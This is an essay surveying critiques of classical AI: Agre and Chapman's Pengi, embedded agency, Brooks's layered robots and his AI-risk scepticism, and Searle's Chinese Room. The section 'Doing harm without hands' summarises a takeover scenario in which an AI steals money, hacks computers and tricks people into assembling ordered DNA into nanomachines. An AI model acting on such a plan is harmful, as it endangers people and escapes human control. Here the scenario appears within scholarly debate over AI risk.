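Agre had been filling notebooks with small episodes from his own life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up. He started by looking for examples of planning, but came to think that he improvised most of what he did. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program based on that idea. Chapman wrote most of the program.

Pengi plays a video game called Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin around a screen full of ice cubes while bees hunt it and can sting it to death. Both the bees and the penguin can kick an ice cube, which slides in a straight line and kills any creature it hits. The bees move partly at random, so a long plan rarely works.

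Pengi's best trick is for attacking a bee that is not in line with any cube. The penguin kicks one cube, A, to the right, and A slides until it hits another cube, B, and stops directly above the bee. The penguin can then go round to the top of A and kick it down toward the bee. A conventional planner might make the same moves, but for different reasons.

| Move | Why a planner's executive makes it | Why Pengi makes it |
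|---|---|---|
| Go to the left of A | It is step 1 | A kick from there would leave A in line with the bee |
| Kick A to the right | It is step 2 | The penguin is next to A and the way to B is clear |
| Go to the top of A | It is step 3 | A is now in line with the bee |
| Kick A down | It is step 4 | The penguin is next to a cube with a clear path to a bee |

If another bee kicks B out of the way after the first move, the planner's remaining steps are useless. Pengi has no planned steps, so it checks the screen again and does whatever now looks best, which may be to run away.

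To make these checks, Pengi's visual system puts a few markers on the picture, much as someone reading a map keeps a finger on a town. To find out where a kicked cube will stop, it starts at the cube, moves along the cube's path and puts a second marker on the first thing in the way. Because it does this on the picture itself, it does not need to simulate the kick on an internal model of the board. The part of Pengi that chooses moves is a fixed network of logic gates with no memory.

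The network can be this simple partly because of how it represents things. A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and track its location. Pengi has categories like "the bee I am attacking", which can apply to different bees at different moments, and the same wiring works for each. Agre called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where.

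Spector's teaching notes, *Situated Activity*, give an even simpler example of order without a plan. The penguin has one rule for running away when something chases it and another for kicking through any wall it runs into. Together they produce a repeating pattern of running and kicking, although neither rule specifies repetition.

Agre reported that Pengi played a little better than he did and sometimes won. But he and Chapman had worked out the tactics themselves and wired them in. Pengi therefore shows that a program can carry out skilled, goal-directed activity without a plan, but not that a program can acquire the skill without one.

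Agre and Chapman also thought that many activities do need plans, and that people use them as they use directions from a friend. They gave three people a one-sentence description of the route from Agre's flat to the subway, about three blocks away. It didn't mention a fence, a parking lot or the missing sign for one of the streets at the crossing. All three people found the station because they could work out what the directions meant at each point, which a simple executive could not have done.

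### The flaw Agre found

Agre admitted in his thesis that nothing is ever behind Pengi, because it always has the whole board in view. He later thought this was a serious flaw (Agre 1997). Pengi sees its world from above, like a diagram in an AI paper, rather than from a place inside it. A cook can ignore most of the kitchen because the things that matter are usually within reach. Pengi has no body or location, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment, and it has to keep shifting its attention. It can keep track of an object only by following it across the screen. Agre concluded that he and Chapman had brought back some of the assumptions they were trying to escape, and that Pengi was not the clear alternative they had hoped for.

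Dreyfus's complaint, that the designers had decided beforehand what could matter, is also fair. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, goes further and argues that no one can program the openness of human existence that Heidegger described. That may be true, but engineers can't use an argument about human existence to predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

### Is it a plan after all?

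The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected that systems of this type would have to be impossibly large. If a system has to store the right action for every possible combination of sensor readings, then 100 on-off sensors already require 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this holds only if the right actions follow no pattern. Ginsberg's example was a set of lettered blocks that a robot has to stack to spell "fruitcake". In one day Chapman wrote a program that copies any stack it can see. He ran it with 45 blocks, which allow about 10^56 arrangements, and its central network had 152 logic gates. It never represents the arrangement as a whole. If there is junk on top of the block it needs, it moves the junk to the table without recording what the junk is. (Its vision was partly a cheat, as Chapman says, because the program read the positions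 of the blocks directly from the simulation.)

Vera and Herbert Simon (1993) raised a more basic challenge in *Situated Action*, arguing that the supposed alternatives to symbol processing were themselves symbol processing. They counted as a symbol any pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns, whether or not anybody is conscious of it. A driver rounding a bend does not think about the steering wheel, but on their account the driver's brain turns the sight of the road into a symbol for "road curves left", which triggers a symbol for "turn left".

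Vera and Simon also attacked an example in Suchman's book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but abandons the plan once on the water and relies on skill. They replied that anyone likely to have to abandon the route would be foolish to attempt the rapids. They added that a plan can be a strategy for choosing each move based on what is happening, rather than a fixed list of moves. They are right about the canoe, but such a strategy is close to what Agre meant by improvisation, so the two sides differ less on this point than they seem to.

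Vera and Simon's best example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of discs of different sizes. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One program solves it by keeping a list of goals in memory and never checks the pegs, so it fails if someone moves a disc partway through. Another program looks for the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg. If something blocks that disc, it looks for the largest disc in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a disc it can move. After each move, it checks the pegs again. This program keeps no list of goals and no model of the puzzle, so it can continue after an interruption. Vera and Simon pointed out that it is still an ordinary symbolic program.

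This shows that symbolic programs can work without stored plans. But it also supports Agre because, as he argued, the pegs record the state of the puzzle so the program doesn't have to, which makes the second program easier to interrupt and restart.

In a reply also titled *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) accused Vera and Simon of a category error. He denied that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols, such as words and diagrams, that people create and then interpret. Agre's thesis, written five years earlier, contains another answer. Agre said that Pengi's wiring could count as a plan if one used the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". Vera and Simon's use of "symbol" has the same problem. They thought that even the neural network in a self-driving vehicle was symbolic, and it is hard to see what system they would have accepted as non-symbolic. According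 to *Situated cognition*, a philosophical assessment of the dispute, Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims but overlooked an important reading of them.

### Why the field could not hear the critique

Agre gave his own explanation of these arguments in 1997, after leaving AI for social science. When he tried to tell colleagues that the field's basic picture of the mind was wrong, they told him to write a program that solved problems better than theirs. He agreed that people learn a lot by building things, but he thought a field should also have room for criticism that does not come with a new system, especially when its members make claims about human knowledge and language. For example, evidence about people can show that the claim "people act by executing plans" is false.

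Building the program did not settle the matter either, because researchers used the word "plan" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a plan was a stored structure that an executive ran like a program, and in the broad sense it was whatever process gives behaviour its order. Agre denied that people live by plans in the narrow sense, but his colleagues heard him deny it in the broad sense, which sounded like a claim that nothing in the mind organises what people do. When he and Chapman built a program that worked differently, someone could always describe it as having knowledge and carrying out plans, and conclude that it was nothing new.

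This explains the exchanges about Pengi's wiring well, but the critics' own term, "situated", was also too broad. In 1988 Agre and Chapman wrote that situated activity is not a special kind of activity, since all activity takes place in some situation. If so, "situated" rules nothing out, and Vera and Simon could fairly say that their programs were situated too.

Agre at first believed in a revolution that would replace AI's foundations, but he came to think that nobody trained in a field can break with it so completely. He also came to think that AI researchers were partly right when they said an idea was not new, and that it took hard work to find out which part was right. He regretted having pushed Heidegger on colleagues who did not want to hear about him. He thought a better critic would predict where a mistaken assumption should cause technical problems, look for those problems, and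 use them to decide what to build next.

### What changed in AI, and what Winograd did instead

In 1997 Agre said that AI based on interaction with the world was an established approach, but he did not claim the credit. Other researchers had reached similar ideas at about the same time, including Rodney Brooks, through his work on robots, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a robot in an unpredictable world must respond to changes rather than blindly follow a program. Chapman also recalled that several people had independently given up on plans in 1985.

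Agre suggested that the Pengi paper became well known because the US military, which paid for much of AI research, was becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots. "Autonomous agents" and "reactive planning" soon became popular topics. He could not tell whether the military's interests had also influenced his own work without his noticing. A foundation that supported military research had paid for most of his doctorate, including months when he read a lot of phenomenology and literary theory.

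Agre and Chapman had not wanted "reactive planning", a phrase they called a contradiction in terms. Chapman insisted that Pengi was not reactive, since it looks ahead to where a cube will go. Most planning researchers kept the plan and treated the changing world as an engineering problem, for example by having the executive run the planner again when something went wrong. Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. In the terms used for the other critiques, the field mostly converted this one.

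Chapman was too sure that systems combining a planner with a reactive part would fail. In 1989 he wrote that they had the worst features of both and were useless, but Vera and Simon describe two that worked. Phoenix fought forest fires in a simulation of Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers used quick reflexes to escape the flames while a slower part made plans. Navlab, a driverless vehicle, followed the road with a neural network and used a map and a planned route to decide where to turn. It drove a half-mile suburban course with three intersections.

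Terry Winograd became famous around 1970 for a program that took typed English commands about toy blocks on a simulated table. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, drew on Heidegger to argue that programmers cannot capture human understanding in advance as a set of facts and options. They recommended designing computers as tools for people. In their view, a good tool goes unnoticed in use, as a steering wheel does, until something breaks down. One of their examples of a breakdown was an email user who tries to send a message and is told that the "mailbox server is reloading", which only an engineer would understand. Winograd later moved from AI to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them.

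Suchman's work was also influential there, and it met much less resistance than in AI. Even Vera and Simon "heartily" endorsed the advice to study how people use computers, which a designer can follow without deciding what a mind is. Agre and Winograd later argued in print over whose technical ideas were new. Each thought the other's were less new than they sounded, and Agre thought they were both right.

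### Chapman and AI risk

The usual argument for AI risk assumes that agents work out what would help them reach their goals. Pengi has goals but does not reason in this way. Its makers wired in ways to escape, so it keeps the penguin alive without working out that a dead penguin cannot kill bees. Instrumental convergence therefore does not apply to it. This offers limited reassurance, because Chapman said that systems like Pengi were not good at solving problems, and people worry about machines that are. Many of today's AI agents do plan, though they write their plans in ordinary English and reinterpret them as they go, which makes the plans more like a friend's directions to the subway than like those of 1980s AI.

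After leaving AI, Chapman founded and sold a biotech software company and began publishing books on the web. Many of his readers are rationalists, members of a community around the forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning, often using probability theory. This community overlaps with the AI risk community. On his website Chapman tells his rationalist readers that formal reasoning isn't enough without a sense of context and purpose, which is recognisably the lesson of Pengi. He also has "intense mixed feelings" about a 2015 summary of research on embodied cognition, which he says on Meaningness is practically identical to a paper he and Agre wrote in 1986.

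Chapman takes AI risk seriously, and his book *Better without AI* (2023) argues against the technology. He considers it "harmful and risky", thinks the promises of a utopian future lack substance, and believes people can probably get the benefits some other way. He accepts that a superintelligence could in principle cause disasters, but says nobody knows how to prevent them. He would rather work on smaller catastrophes. He thinks people should worry about the power that AI systems gain or give to others, and that asking whether a machine has a mind is a distraction. His main present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which he thinks already does serious damage to politics and culture.

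His emphasis on power fits Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, which assumes only that AI systems are good at the tasks that bring power. The two disagree about what to do. If nobody knows how to prevent the worst outcomes, that could just as well be a reason to study them more.

When Chapman criticized rationalists' enthusiasm for Bayesian probability, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2013 that its main value was in teaching people to hold beliefs with degrees of confidence. But a substantial reply to *Better without AI* from AI risk researchers is hard to find, so for now the book is one of the critiques they have ignored.

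### Embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in 2018 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of AI risk. They criticize standard theories of rational choice for describing an agent that stands outside its world. They illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game through a screen and acts through a controller. He can in principle keep a model of the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is an agent in the real world. The world is bigger than she is, so she cannot have a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can alter her, and she may have to reason about herself.

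Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four areas:

- **Decision theory** asks how Emmy should compare her options when her own choice is one of the events in the world she is modelling.
- **Embedded world-models** concerns how she can represent a world that is larger than she is and contains her.
- **Robust delegation** deals with how she can build a more capable successor, or improve herself, and be confident that the result will still pursue her goals. One difficulty here, the Löbian obstacle, is a relative of Gödel's theorem.
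- **Subsystem alignment** is about preventing parts of an agent from working against the whole.

Pengi is in Alexei's position, and Agre found nearly this flaw in it. Agre and Horswill (1997) also used the word "embedding", in *Lifeworld Analysis*, for an agent's place among customs, habitual paths, tools and other agents. They studied how such surroundings make activity easier to compute. For example, a cook who keeps the knives in one drawer does not have to search for them. For Demski and Garrabrant, being part of the world mostly makes things harder, because it breaks the mathematics that defines a rational agent. They want to repair that picture of a rational agent rather than replace it as Agre wanted to.

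They do not seem to have got the idea from Agre. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, and from MIRI's earlier work on decision theory and self-reference. Their references do not appear to include Suchman, Winograd, Agre or Chapman. Most likely, they reached a similar complaint through the mathematics, thirty years after Agre reached his through washing dishes.

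## Rodney Brooks and the argument that intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory while Agre and Chapman were there. Like them, he had given up on robots that make a plan and then carry it out. But their program Pengi only played a video game, while Brooks thought researchers would get to intelligence by building machines with bodies and having them operate in ordinary rooms. He later co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and became one of the best-known experts to tell the public not to worry about AI.

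### A robot built in layers

According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a robot needed a sensing system that turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world, followed by the usual planner and executive. The robot could do nothing useful until all three parts worked, and an error in the model spoiled every later step.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, instead divided the work into layers, each of which connects the sensors to the motors and produces one complete kind of behaviour. He called this a "subsumption architecture". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) describes his first robot, Allen, a wheeled machine with a ring of sonar sensors and three layers.

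The lowest layer keeps Allen from hitting things. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and drives the robot in the direction of the combined push. With only this layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until somebody walked up to it, then moved away.

The next layer makes Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picks a random direction, adds the pushes from nearby obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. It "subsumes" the lower layer by overriding its output while still using its calculation of those pushes.

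The top layer makes Allen explore. It uses the sonar to find a distant open space and replaces the random direction with one that leads there. If someone steps in the way, the layers below steer around them. The top layer then uses the wheels' rotation to calculate how far the robot has strayed, and corrects its course.

The lower layers kept running when Brooks added a new one, so if the exploring layer failed, Allen could still wander around without hitting the furniture. Brooks could also test each layer in a real room before he built the next. Allen reached the third of the eight levels of competence listed in the 1986 paper. The higher levels included building a map, making plans to change the world and reasoning about how objects behave.

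### The world as its own model

Allen has no central map, which would go out of date whenever someone moved a chair. It relies on current sonar readings instead. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks generalised from robots like Allen and argued that it is better to use the world as its own model. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later protest that he had rejected only the traditional kind of internal representation, in which the program keeps an objective model of the world and tracks each object in it. Many readers had thought he was rejecting all internal representations.

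The idea works well for things a robot's sensors can detect. But the sensors can't show it a room it has left, or what would happen if it dropped a cup. It needs memory for the first and prediction for the second, and both are models of a sort.

Brooks also argued from evolution for starting with bodies. It took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving around and reacting to the world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both.

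The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

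People often cite Moravec's paradox in support of Brooks, but it can also be used against him. If computers can reason easily even when they see and move poorly, a machine might become very good at reasoning without ever having a body. Evolution produced perception and movement before reasoning, but that doesn't mean engineers must follow the same order.

### What the robots achieved

Brooks's approach caused what Gat calls a "firestorm of interest", and for a few years the robots improved quickly. Genghis, a six-legged robot, weighed less than a kilogram and had model-aeroplane servos in its legs. Two people built it in twelve weeks, according to A History of AI, to support Brooks's proposal that swarms of cheap robots should explore other planets instead of one expensive rover. Another robot, Herbert, searched offices for empty drink cans and collected them.

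The biggest success was commercial. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks says iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* also calls Amazon's warehouse robots direct descendants of Allen. That overstates the connection, since the early warehouse robots followed routes assigned by a central computer.

Progress did not continue up the list of eight levels. Gat thought subsumption reached a plateau after Herbert, partly because the layers were hard to design independently and changing one could upset the others. Brooks conceded in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that nothing built so far came close to what people had dreamed of. Many roboticists settled on a three-layer compromise, with fast reflexes at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a middle layer that chooses which reflexes to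 use. In 1992 Brooks's group started work on Cog, a robot with a humanlike upper body, but it never acquired anything like human intelligence.

Mobile robotics researchers adopted much of Brooks's critique and credited him for it, but they did not adopt his view that planning could wait.

### Three things "needs a body" can mean

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean that a machine needs one to become intelligent, to be intelligent at all, or to affect the world. Today's language models, which learn mainly from text and images, are a useful test of each claim.

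Language models are strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs a body to become intelligent. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it learned mathematics without a body. Brooks admits in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that language models surprised him. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world before it could use language well, and these models did without it. A defender of the claim can reply, as with Dreyfus, that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from. That is true, but it is a weaker claim, because the body need not be the machine's.

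The stronger claim still has supporters. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that China treats robots and other physical systems as a critical route to human-level AI, while most big Western companies rely on language models. This shows the idea is influential, though a country with a large manufacturing sector has other reasons to want robots.

Vision gives the defender better evidence. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of 2,876 short questions about things that people can easily see, covering seven kinds of perception, from reading text in an image to visual tracking. Models showed consistent weaknesses on them. A poor score suggests that a system lacks abilities people use every day, though a good score would not prove that it is reliable overall.

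Other tests show a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark, attributed 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to perception, such as misjudging which way something faces, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The best model in Stanford HAI's report read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

These mistakes would not have surprised Moravec, but they are weak evidence that a machine needs a body, because a person with lifelong paralysis can learn to read a clock. Better training on pictures might fix the problem. The evidence would be stronger if models trained on data from robots made far fewer of these mistakes than models trained on the same amount of ordinary video.

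Whether a machine needs a body to be intelligent depends mostly on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes catching a ball, a language model lacks part of it by definition. Other versions of the claim are less trivial. For example, Melanie Mitchell suggests that goals depend on having a body, and François Chollet suggests that a brain works only together with a suitable environment.

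Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between *situated* and *embodied* systems, and he repeats the distinction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). A situated system responds to the here and now of the world instead of to an abstract description. An embodied system has a body and gets immediate physical feedback from what it does. A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. A robot with a face that holds a good conversation is situated but barely embodied. By these definitions, an AI agent that clicks a button on a web page, sees an error message and tries something else is situated without having a body. Software can therefore have much of what Suchman and Agre said was missing from AI.

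### Brooks tells people to relax

The claim about affecting the world matters most for AI risk. Brooks came close to making it in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published a few months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject famous. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm, a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools". He thought this would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, he said, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

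Brooks drew his evidence from machines he knew well. A Roomba can detect a staircase, and it circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt rattling in its suction system. But it has no concept of people and treats them like any other obstacle. Brooks also said that deep learning could label a picture of a cat without grasping that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. That example is now out of date, since any current chatbot can explain the difference.

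MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replied that Bostrom was worried that a system very good at planning might pursue a badly chosen goal and treat people as resources or competition, not that it would be malevolent. Stuart Russell similarly argued that an optimiser often pushes anything its instructions leave out to an extreme, which is terrible if people care about it.

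MIRI also objected to what Brooks said about timing. He had cited Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 forecasts to show that everyone was guessing, then confidently said that malevolent AI was hundreds of years away. Kaj Sotala pointed out the mismatch in a comment on the essay. MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who has seen many flying machines fail and could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but has no basis for saying it would take centuries. Even a long wait might not be a reason to relax, because if human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250 years away, people would still have to start early on safety.

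MIRI had the stronger argument, though not everyone in its circles thought so at the time. In the LessWrong thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter agreed with most of what Brooks had said and called safety research "probably mostly premature".

### Doing harm without hands

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI with an internet connection could make or steal money, break into computers, and persuade, trick or hire people to do physical work for it. One scenario in the book comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, either by paying or by tricking them. The mixture forms a primitive microscopic machine, which the AI uses to build better ones.

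*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the extinction argument, says that the leading companies want AI that can do anything a person can, from theoretical physics to "deftly navigating social environments". Neither requires hands, and someone with good social skills can usually get other people to do physical tasks for them.

This reply succeeds against the claim that a machine without a body can't do serious harm. Heads of government can start wars with little physical effort of their own. Brooks's own phrase, "and/or other tools", can include a network connection.

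The reply is weaker when the feared outcome is human extinction. A dictator depends on soldiers and engineers who can refuse orders, and an AI running in data centres depends on people who repair the power lines and make the chips. If it killed everyone before robots could do that work, it would soon stop running. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this difficulty by supposing that the AI can quickly invent a replacement for human labour, which a sceptic would dispute. An AI could also leave people alive and working under its control, which would still be a catastrophe and would need far fewer robots.

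Brooks's pessimism about robot hands is relevant to how soon an AI could do without people. But his timetable assumes that human engineers do the research. Machines that were better engineers than people might improve robots faster, though they would still have to run physical experiments and build factories.

Forecasts of human-level AI often combine physical and intellectual work. A 2013 survey, which MIRI quotes in a reply to Brooks, asked the most cited AI researchers when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2050, assuming that science continued without interruption. Professions include nursing and building work, so limited robot dexterity could delay that date. But an AI that can't make a bed might still have most of the abilities that Carlsmith's version of the risk argument requires.

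### Sins and scorecards

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) attacked forecasts about AI. One sin is to mistake performance for competence. If a person says a photo shows people playing frisbee, we can assume they also know roughly how big a frisbee is and whether you can eat one, but we can't assume this about a program that produces the same caption. Another sin is to credit future technology with magical powers, so that nobody can say what its limits are. The seventh is to underestimate how long a working invention takes to come into wide use.

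These are good warnings, and the one about magic applies to some stories about superintelligence. But they are about bad arguments for a conclusion and don't show that the conclusion is false.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which few critics do, and promised to review it every January until 2050. The last full scorecard is from January 2026. In an update that summer he dropped the long tables and settled some predictions early.

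| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's assessment by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Arrived in 2023: language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, settled 18 months early |
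| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | Correct, settled 18 months early |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks says that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. This is fair for robots, and he was much closer than the company founders he was arguing with. But he scores his own predictions, and he oddly counts language models as the big thing *beyond* deep learning, although he explains in the same scorecard that they are built from deep networks with many more layers. He also admits that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing.

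Most of the robot predictions say that something won't happen before a certain date. They have been more accurate than the hype, but a person who simply expected slow progress in robotics would also have done well. They are also mainly about machines that move, so a good record there gives little support to the advice to relax about software.

### Why hands are hard

In the September 2025 essay, Brooks explains why he expects humanoid robots to remain clumsy. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train them on videos of people doing chores, but Brooks argues that video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped and fumbled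 matches and took about four times as long, even though she could still see normally.

Brooks anticipates the objection that people had also doubted whether learning from huge amounts of data would work for speech, images and text. He replies that in each of those cases engineers first converted the data into a form suited to the task, often by copying human or animal biology. Image-recognition networks, for example, detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea that came partly from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Engineers have been recording and transmitting sound and images for a century, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

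He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most of them learn a direct link from current sensor readings to motor commands. Brooks suspects that people using their hands often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This is a surprising view for him to hold, because his own early robot, Allen, linked sensing closely to action.

The argument about touch is plausible but not conclusive. A reader commented under the essay that language models had also lacked what everyone considered the right kind of data, and added that there is no internet-sized dataset on dexterity, which may be the bigger obstacle. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) likewise says the speed of progress will depend on the supply of high-quality training data.

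### Robot learning in 2026, and where it came from

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI. Robots already deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. In warehouses they also pick and pack thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability, because the owner can design the building around them. Homes are more difficult for robots. Systems from the company Physical Intelligence can fold laundry and tidy up in houses they were not trained in, but they succeeded only about 52% of the time on a harder set of tasks that included unlocking a door with a key. No robot could assemble IKEA furniture. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, and few could transfer a skill to new objects and places.

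One of their examples counts against a claim by Brooks, who wrote in January 2026 that humanoid robots had not demonstrated any practical work. The Chinese battery maker CATL has deployed such robots to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and the company claims 99% reliability and human speed. This is a single factory task, but a fiddly one. The general problem was still open in November 2026, when the AI100 report, part of a long-running study of the field, listed embodied AI among the grand challenges, according to Robohub.

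The methods behind the recent progress come mostly from scaling, which means training large networks on ever more data. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts with a model trained on broad data and then adjusts it to the job. Often that model was trained on text and images. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such general model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the general model did as well or better on nearly every task. Brooks expected reasoning to be built on top of movement, but these engineers often start with a model that has no experience of movement and then train it to control a robot arm.

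Many of the new robots resemble Brooks's in going straight from camera images to movements without building an explicit map, as his robot Allen did with sonar. The company 1X instead has its robots generate a video of what should happen next and work out their actions from it, so they rely on a model of the world, which Brooks advised against. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help decide what needs doing, while other software controls the limbs. This is closer to the three-layer compromise that roboticists adopted after subsumption stalled.

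## John Searle's Chinese Room

Dreyfus, Agre and Brooks expected machines built in the usual way to fail at things people do easily. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, was willing to suppose that they would succeed, but he argued that a computer that only ran a program could converse exactly like a person and still understand nothing. According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this has probably been the most widely discussed philosophical argument in its field. The argument has had little effect on people who worry about AI risk, because a machine that understands nothing can still be dangerous.

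### A man with a rule book

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) begins with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because Schank had given it general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers thought such a program literally understood the story. Searle called their view "strong AI", the claim that a computer running the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

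To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background information about restaurants, the second is a story about a hamburger, and the third is a list of questions. The symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

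### The argument in four lines

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in numbered steps, which in plainer words are:

1. Programs are purely formal. They have syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols.
2. Minds have contents. Their thoughts have semantics, or meaning.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

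The first premise is that a program's rules identify symbols by their form. The same program can run on silicon chips or, in Searle's example, on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. The second premise is that people's thoughts are about something, as when they think about an election. Philosophers call this property intentionality.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which the room is supposed to support. Searle also said that at one level the premise is true by definition, since syntax and semantics are different things. But one thing can still produce a different thing, as a cow makes milk from grass. No definition can settle whether the right kind of symbol handling, on a large enough scale, produces meaning, so the argument depends on the room.

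Searle thought that machines could think, since he considered people to be biological machines. He left open whether somebody could build a thinking machine out of silicon. He argued that it would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. But he could not say which of the brain's powers matter, so his test is hard to apply to any actual machine.

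### The replies

Searle presented the Chinese Room argument to AI researchers and labelled each reply with the places where he had heard it. The systems reply came from Berkeley. Its proponents grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. They argue that the system as a whole understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker does even though no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does.

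Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The man would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Some defenders replied that a subsystem in his head understood Chinese even though he didn't. Searle objected that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the stomach also processes information in a sense, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

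Searle's answer has a gap because he assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him can. But a laptop can keep working perfectly while an older computer it is simulating crashes, so a system running inside another can have properties that the other lacks. Searle does better when he asks why anyone should believe that the subsystem understands. The only evidence is that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. So the systems reply blocks his proof, but it doesn't show that the room understands Chinese.

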